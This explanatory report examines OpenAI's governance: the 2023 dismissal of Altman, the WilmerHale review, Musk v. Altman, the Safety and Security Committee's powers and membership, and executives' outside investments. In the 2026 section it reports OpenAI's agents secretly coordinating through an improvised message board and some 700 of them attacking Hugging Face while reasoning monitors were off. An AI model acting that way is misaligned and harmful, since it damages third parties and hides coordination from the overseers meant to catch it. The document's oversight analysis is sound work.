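The OpenAI Startup Fund uses money from Microsoft and other outside partners to invest in young AI companies. Although it carried OpenAI's name, Altman legally owned it. Toner said in the 2024 interview that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the directors began asking about the fund after one of them overheard a conversation about it at a dinner party in the summer of 2023.

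Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. He gave up control in spring 2024.

If OpenAI's account is correct, Altman made no money from the fund, and his claim to have no financial interest was not false in this respect. But he controlled which start-ups received the money, and many of them might become OpenAI's customers or competitors. A director judging Altman's independence would have wanted to know that. The trial also produced evidence about his personal investments in other companies, which raise a more direct question about conflicts of interest.

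### Statements about safety reviews

OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. For example, Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

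In another case, Murati testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo covered what appears to be the same episode, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer.

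Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said. Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence because Altman made the statement to her. But it concerns what he told an executive, not the board, and he might have misunderstood the lawyers. The GPT-4 episode is more relevant to the board's work because it involved a statement to directors that one of them could check against a document.

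Taylor and Summers answered the general charge but not these examples, writing that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. Altman testified at the trial that he considered himself honest and trustworthy, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can signal their intentions on AI. *Decoding Intentions* suggested that Anthropic had shown restraint by delaying Claude's release, and contrasted this with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Altman complained that a director should not criticise the company in public. Sutskever agreed with him at the time. He testified that the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and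 supported it at least once.

Toner alleges that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner to leave, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told Charles Duhigg, for a December 2023 article in The New Yorker, that Altman accepted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

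McCauley's opinion mattered because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the board's six votes, one short of a majority. With her vote, they could have removed Toner, and the three would then have had a majority of the remaining five. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), the essayist Gwern argued that Altman could have used that majority to appoint directors who agreed with him, and so controlled the board permanently. This would have required Sutskever to stay on Altman's side, but he was preparing to vote against Altman. Still, the possibility of such a majority may explain why the outside directors saw the dispute over the paper as a threat to the board's independence.

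### Why the dismissal failed

The directors gave the public very little explanation. They said in a statement, reported by Fortune (2023), that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", but they gave no examples. On Sunday they issued another statement, again without details, saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met, without seeing any of the evidence.

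Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to dismiss Altman. She also said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her own information had contributed to that decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

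According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after dismissing Altman, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first, but he remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said that Toner was the director most in favour. The discussions soon ended without a deal. OpenAI's executives warned the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board could defend that position in theory, since its duty was to humanity rather than to the company, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

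Many employees also expected to sell shares soon. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value in early 2023. The sale had not closed when the board dismissed Altman, and the buyers had little reason to complete it at that price if the staff left.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. He also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff, which gave them a safe way to leave. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, having decided that removing Altman was not worth losing the company.

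The letter's 750 signatures are weak evidence of Altman's honesty, because the employees had not seen the memo and had other reasons to sign. They stood to lose a lot of money if he stayed away, and once most of their colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being in an awkward position if he came back. Toner said in 2024 that employees had been told the only alternatives were Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company. But many may simply have admired him.

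The directors also came under legal pressure to resign. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned her the directors would breach their duties if they stayed and OpenAI fell apart. She called this an "intimidation tactic", according to Fortune (2023), and said OpenAI was a "very unusual organization" whose mission came before its investors.

On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he accepted an investigation into what had happened.

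The four directors had the votes to dismiss Altman and some of the evidence they needed, but they badly misjudged how employees would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way." The directors might have known better if they had been on friendlier terms with the staff, although they could hardly have asked employees about dismissing Altman without him finding out.

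### The WilmerHale review

The committee that supervised the investigation consisted of Taylor and Summers. They interviewed several law firms and chose two partners at WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to a December update from OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, OpenAI's executives and the former board's advisers.

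OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but too quickly and without warning important people, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

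OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary does not mention the Startup Fund, ChatGPT, the safety reviews or Toner's paper, or address whether Altman had misled the directors. It concludes that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That means the directors believed he had not been candid, but leaves open whether they were right. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal does not show that the dismissal was unjustified, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

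Taylor and Summers had no part in the original dispute, and Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But they owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. If they had concluded that he lied, they would have had to consider dismissing him again, knowing that most of the staff had just threatened to resign over his dismissal. No court examined their independence the way the Court of Chancery examined the independence of the Stanford professors in *Oracle*. On the day the summary appeared, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

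The board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses one problem from 2023, when the directors' evidence came mainly from two executives who feared what would happen if Altman found out.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the later testimony comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million in its early years, accused them of betraying its nonprofit mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor to his company, xAI.

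Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a jury of nine in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late. The jury had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for about two hours. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading for an appeal with its main claims untested.

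Musk's lawyers used the 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's credibility as a witness, but the jury did not have to decide whether he had misled the board. The verdict therefore neither clears him nor confirms the former directors' account. The trial is useful for its sworn testimony, though most of the witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever and Murati both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also still owned part of OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This gave him a financial reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more believable.

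### A misled board or a badly handled dismissal?

Toner has described the decision in similar terms ever since. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she said that the directors were not getting the information they needed to do their job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. Her account suggests that the dismissal was a reasonable response to someone who had made oversight unworkable. WilmerHale's summary supports a view less favorable to the board, that relations broke down and inexperienced directors reacted too fast. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, said that the process was rushed and the board "inexperienced."

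The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of both. OpenAI has not denied that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from outside or that Altman owned the Startup Fund. His failure to tell the board about either was a serious omission, even if he had innocent reasons. The claims that he lied outright depend more on individual memories. Murati's first-hand testimony makes them more credible than they were in 2023, when the directors had a memo by a colleague who had not checked what she told him.

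The criticism of the directors' methods is harder to answer. They could have hired a law firm to interview Kwon, Lightcap and the others before they voted, or put Altman on leave during the interviews. They would then have had facts to show to employees and Microsoft. Toner said in her 2024 interview that the directors acted quickly because Altman would try to stop them if he heard about their plans, and Sutskever feared the same. That fear was probably justified, given how quickly Altman organised his return. But their haste also meant that nobody asked him for his side of the story, and that the directors discovered how little support they had only after they had dismissed him.

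## How independent is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now?

The board formed after Sam Altman's return set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left the committee four months later. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its power to stop a model's release. Outsiders had their first chance to judge how effective the committee's powers were after the attack on Hugging Face the following summer.

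### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The SSC began with four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

OpenAI had just broken up its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI, and both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) noted that many of the new committee's members had sided with Altman. Of the five employees on the committee, two had resigned when the board dismissed him, and the other three had signed the letter demanding his return. D'Angelo was the only member who had voted to remove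 him. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that she did not expect Altman's fellow members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice".

The 90-day review led OpenAI to restructure the SSC. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee with four members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He had joined the board the month before, and OpenAI (2024) cited his research on making AI models harder to manipulate and on finding ways past their safeguards. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) that Altman was no longer a member. Taylor and the employees were no longer on the committee either.

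Besides making recommendations, the new SSC could join the full board in delaying a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models and report to it regularly, including after release. It would also approve the company's framework for deciding whether a model was ready. After Altman left the committee, he no longer helped to judge his own company's safety claims, but his executives still supplied most of the briefings. The committee's promised meetings with the safety and security teams were important because they would give it another source of information.

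For more than a year, the public did not know whether the SSC had ever delayed a model. Kolter declined to say in a late 2025 Associated Press interview, published as The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions.

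Kolter's testimony that the SSC has delayed models is the best evidence that it does more than listen to briefings. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has never asked for a delay they had much reason to resist.

### What the 2025 agreements added

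Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. But before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have weakened the SSC at any time, and now OpenAI has to answer to Delaware and California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The memorandum with the California Attorney General ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles any dispute about it.

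The SSC can halt a release or allow it only with extra safeguards. Its power over earlier stages is less clear. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", but the only drastic step it mentions is halting a release. If the committee could act only at release, it would be too late to prevent an accident during training or testing.

A second provision may fill this gap. OpenAI Group and the Foundation had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. If those actions include training runs and internal tests, the SSC could stop them too. OpenAI has not published the contract, though California's attorney general was entitled to a copy. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which some directors might see as a safety matter and others as ordinary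 business.

The mission-only rule for safety and security decisions binds the SSC's members as well as OpenAI Group's directors. In the invented case of the delayed model, they would have to ignore the chief executive's $300 million loss and the fall in the share price. But a director could still sincerely argue for a quick release on the grounds that OpenAI's mission, to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, requires it to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

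The SSC's chair can attend the meetings of OpenAI Group's board and see its papers, but he cannot vote there because the agreements bar him from being a director of the Group. The memorandum also requires the Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff, research, models and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This goes further than a director's right to inspect records, because the SSC could ask the Foundation to obtain engineers and a model and run a new test.

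It is unclear whether the SSC has any staff of its own. In September 2026, *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Asked at the trial about safety research staff, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the Group does the research, but the SSC exists to provide a check from outside the Group.

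The Foundation must also tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority, and give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the Group or in the Group's mission. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. California's agreement does not mention changes in the SSC's membership, so the Foundation's board, on which Altman has a vote, could presumably replace Kolter with a more compliant chair without warning California, as long as the new chair was not a director of OpenAI Group.

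California's attorney general can also meet senior executives of the Group every quarter and directors from the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. Unless these directors also sit on the SSC, the attorney general may hear about the SSC's work second-hand.

### Who sits on the committee and the two boards?

Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board are also directors of OpenAI Group. The SSC appears to have five members, assuming nobody has left since the Associated Press counted four in late 2025.

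| SSC member | Joined the SSC | Director of OpenAI Group? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | No, but may attend its meetings |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No, but is a non-voting observer on its board |

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the same day it revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement did not give either man a seat on the SSC. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of running large financial companies. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he has experience monitoring a company's risks, though mostly financial ones. Quartz (2026) connected the appointments with OpenAI's preparations for a possible share sale.

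Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. In his personal statement, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He said his decision to join neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices.

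Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government from the appearance that an OpenAI director is influencing its decisions, but they do not limit his work on the SSC. The announcement lists no recusal from OpenAI's decisions about the center, such as how much access to give it.

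Both agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades the company on its commitments, says Christiano's appointment met this requirement but calls it last-minute and the bare minimum. He joined about seven weeks before the deadline, which supports the criticism. Delaware's version requires two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and OpenAI now has them. The memorandum with California refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP is its name for the Foundation). "Current" more likely means anyone on the board when the deadline arrives, but if it meant someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not count.

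*OpenAI Report Card* makes two other claims that need correcting. It states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The duty falls on OpenAI Group, which must provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the provision doesn't mention the SSC. The page also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. The memorandum required the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation to stay the same, and Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, found no public change to that mission since.

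### Does the overlap defeat the committee's independence?

Critics argue that the Foundation cannot control OpenAI Group if the same people run both, an argument that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes in detail. Most of the people who hold the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the Group's directors would be using it on themselves. If they became loyal mainly to the business, the power would be almost worthless. Even honest and careful directors would struggle to keep track of which organisation they were acting for. Several directors' business ties to OpenAI add to the problem.

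The statement also identifies the threat of removal by shareholders as a pressure on directors. The Group's shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could use this power to punish directors who they thought cared too much about the mission. This would be difficult in practice, because if every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour.

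The other pressure is financial. The Foundation holds a warrant that will give it more shares in OpenAI Group if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The restructuring valued the company at $500 billion and the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, so the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The mission-only rule forbids the SSC's members from considering the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But a director might count the Foundation's gains as part of the mission, reasoning that a richer charity could do more for humanity.

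OpenAI mainly argues that its rules make the overlap harmless. The Foundation and the Group have the same mission, so in principle a director of both serves one purpose. The mission-only rule covers safety decisions, where the conflict with profit is most dangerous. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, and directors of both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to KPBS (2025).

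Some overlap may also be useful in practice, because directors who sit on both boards know what the business is planning and can dismiss its chief executive. A safety committee of outsiders would lack that knowledge and power, and executives might tell it less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. If the SSC discovered that an executive had misled it, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone could raise the matter as members of the board the executive works for.

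Two of the SSC's five members (40%), Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board, compared with two of the full board's eleven (18%). If the committee decides by majority vote, they could stop a release by persuading one other member. The critics' argument is stronger for the full board, which chooses the SSC's members and decides what resources the Foundation needs from OpenAI Group. If Kolter asked for ten engineers and the Group refused, nine of the eleven people settling the dispute would also be directors of the Group.

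### The committee's part in the events of 2026

Most of the important safety decisions that OpenAI has disclosed since the restructuring came from its employees or executives.

| Event | Who is known to have decided | The SSC's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed releases, before May 2026 | SSC requested the delays | Kolter testified to it; models and dates not disclosed |
| Cyber tests continued on 27 June and resumed on 7 July | OpenAI's staff | Not publicly known |
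| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, with outside researchers | Oversees the investigation, according to OpenAI |
| Pause and restart of training, August | OpenAI | None in Not For Private Gain's account |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | OpenAI | Not specified in its November statement |

The Hugging Face attack developed over about two months. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were communicating through an improvised message board from 12 May. OpenAI's staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance. In July, about 700 agents took part in a weekend-long attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and only did so after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The company has acknowledged that, during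 these tests, it was not running the monitors that check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

None of this involved releasing a model, so the SSC's best-known power would not have helped. The committee could have intervened if executives told it about the message board in May or the server crash in July. If they did, the SSC also failed to recognise the danger, and it is now overseeing an investigation that ought to cover its own conduct. If they did not, the investigation should explain why OpenAI's reporting system left out the committee that oversees safety.

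The safety leadership that would normally warn the committee was also changing. Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, announced his departure a few days before the company disclosed the attack. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* that OpenAI had named an interim successor and placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in a model's development. That would be an improvement, but the head of safety now reports to somebody who is responsible for research, which makes it more important that the SSC can speak to the safety team alone.

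OpenAI gave outsiders some access to internal records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

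GPT-6 Astra gave the SSC a better opportunity to use its powers, because OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model it knew to be dangerous. It had rated Astra's hacking abilities as critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version set out no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra critical without making the update. In August the company had paused some training and testing, announced new safeguards and promised to revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in September.

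The SSC should have had a say in this release at several points. In 2024 OpenAI made it responsible for approving the safety framework, and in 2025 it gained the right to approve safety and security actions. Releasing a model with critical hacking abilities is hard to describe as anything other than such an action. Either the committee approved the release and its safeguards, or OpenAI interpreted the approval right narrowly enough to go ahead without the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain's account, written before the release, does not establish which happened. Christiano joined the committee a few days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

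OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the plan after internal safety tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it holds back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards." It presented the decision as its own and did not credit the SSC. It added that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC.

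The word "may" is weaker than an approval right. OpenAI may have chosen it because the post covers hundreds of small decisions that no board committee could review. But the post also covers the decision to release a model to the public, and that sentence doesn't make clear whether the SSC has to approve it. It is a good sign that OpenAI's management accepted the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but this does not show that the SSC could have imposed a delay on executives who wanted to go ahead.

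Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The SSC's behaviour is difficult to verify because its proceedings are confidential, and the one detailed statement about its use of its powers came out in a lawsuit about something else. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to use it to explain what the SSC knew before the attack and when it has delayed a model. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of why a model was dangerous might help people misuse it, but OpenAI could publish the number and length of delays without that risk.

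### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that these groups were responsible for overseeing safety and that the dismissals directly affected it.

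All three had done work related to what the committee oversees. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and tested whether models were misaligned. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They gave their own version of several episodes:

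- Korbak and Balesni had shared information with outside safety organisations as part of their jobs. OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was going on, and Korbak had tried to follow them.
- Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. He had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
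- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- None of them had leaked information to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

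In the letter, they also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

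The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside organisations. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang wrote on X that the three were not the first to be pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

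OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They stood by the dismissals and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in them. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private. They agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said contracts with outside evaluators were nearly ready.

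OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found, and METR. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened.

The public can't tell who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has released no evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version. The SSC is much better placed to judge, since it could read the investigation file and interview the people involved. Those include the board members with whom Balesni says he discussed his work, who know whether he is telling the truth. If any of them sit on the SSC, they would be witnesses and should leave the inquiry to the other members. It is unclear whether the committee has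 investigated or answered the letter, since the published reply came from the research leaders.

The committee has a reason to investigate even if all three researchers broke the rules. In 2024 OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety teams, and that contact is useful only if employees will tell the committee things their managers would rather keep quiet. An engineer who is unsure why three colleagues lost their jobs may say less. The agreements with the attorneys general do not give the SSC a say in dismissing safety staff, unless OpenAI counts dismissals among the "safety and security" actions that the committee has a right to approve.

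## What do boards know about executives' outside investments?

A committee that weighs an executive's advice needs to know about the executive's outside investments. Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but at the end of 2025 he held more than $2 billion of investments in companies that had done business with it. The public learned this in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers displayed a list of the investments in court. OpenAI's directors presumably knew about some of them earlier, but the company has never published the policy they use to review deals with such companies.

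### How a board should handle a conflict

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive owns 20% of a small power company, and the developer is thinking of buying electricity from it. He should tell the board about his stake and about any part he played in suggesting the deal. He should then leave the negotiation and the vote to people with no interest in the power company. The remaining directors should compare the terms with other offers. If the power company charges $90 per megawatt-hour and a similar supplier charges $70, a contract for a million megawatt-hours a year would cost the developer an extra $20 million a year. The minutes should record who knew what, who left the room and why the directors accepted the price.

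The chief executive could profit from the contract even if its price is fair. If investors valued the power company at $3 billion instead of $1 billion because of the contract, the chief executive's stake would gain $400 million on paper. The directors therefore also have to ask whether the developer would have wanted this deal if someone else had owned the shares.

Delaware law gives companies a reason to follow most of these steps. Since SB 21, a deal in which a director or officer has an interest is safe from most legal challenges if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, without gross negligence, and with knowledge of the material facts, including the interested person's part in initiating it. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal. A company can also rely on a vote of disinterested shareholders or prove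 that the deal was fair.

A company can disclose a conflict of interest and still manage it badly, though bad management doesn't always cause a loss. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company, for about $2.6 billion. Elon Musk was publicly known to be the chairman and largest shareholder of both companies, but Tesla's board did not form an independent committee. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that Musk had been more involved than he should have been, but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

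### What companies have to publish

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to describe their related-party transactions. The rule, Item 404 of Regulation S-K, covers deals above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a close relative of either, or a holder of more than 5% of a class of voting shares has a material interest. The company must disclose the person's name, the size of the deal and the size of the person's interest. It must also describe its policy for approving these deals and identify any that bypassed the policy. A company's first prospectus must cover three financial years. Nasdaq and the NYSE also require the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review each deal.

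Under Item 404, an interest does not count as material if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, from owning less than 10% of that company, or from both. The 10% limit applies to the combined holdings of all the insiders and large shareholders the rule covers. It applies regardless of the stake's value, so an executive could own $600 million of a supplier's shares without triggering the rule. The exchanges define related-party transactions by reference to Item 404, so their review requirement wouldn't apply either.

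Private companies have to publish almost nothing. If their accounts are audited, the notes normally describe important dealings with related parties, but only investors and lenders can read them. Exame's *Musk x Altman* (2026) points out that OpenAI has no legal duty to make its data public while it remains private.

### Altman's stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI

The court document named nine companies and valued Altman's holdings as of 31 December 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The last column below estimates whether Item 404 would have required disclosure if OpenAI had been publicly traded.

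| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Would Item 404 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | Yes, at roughly 31% of the company |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | Probably not, at under 1% |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Depends on his percentage |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | Probably not |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million in March 2024 | Probably not, at just under 9% in 2024 |
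| Lattice, Humane, Software Applications, Formation Bio | Software, devices and drug development | Not reported | Depends on his percentage |

The figure for Helion assumes that the document used the company's $5.4 billion valuation from January 2025. If these estimates are right, the lawsuit revealed more about Altman's interests than a stock market listing would have.

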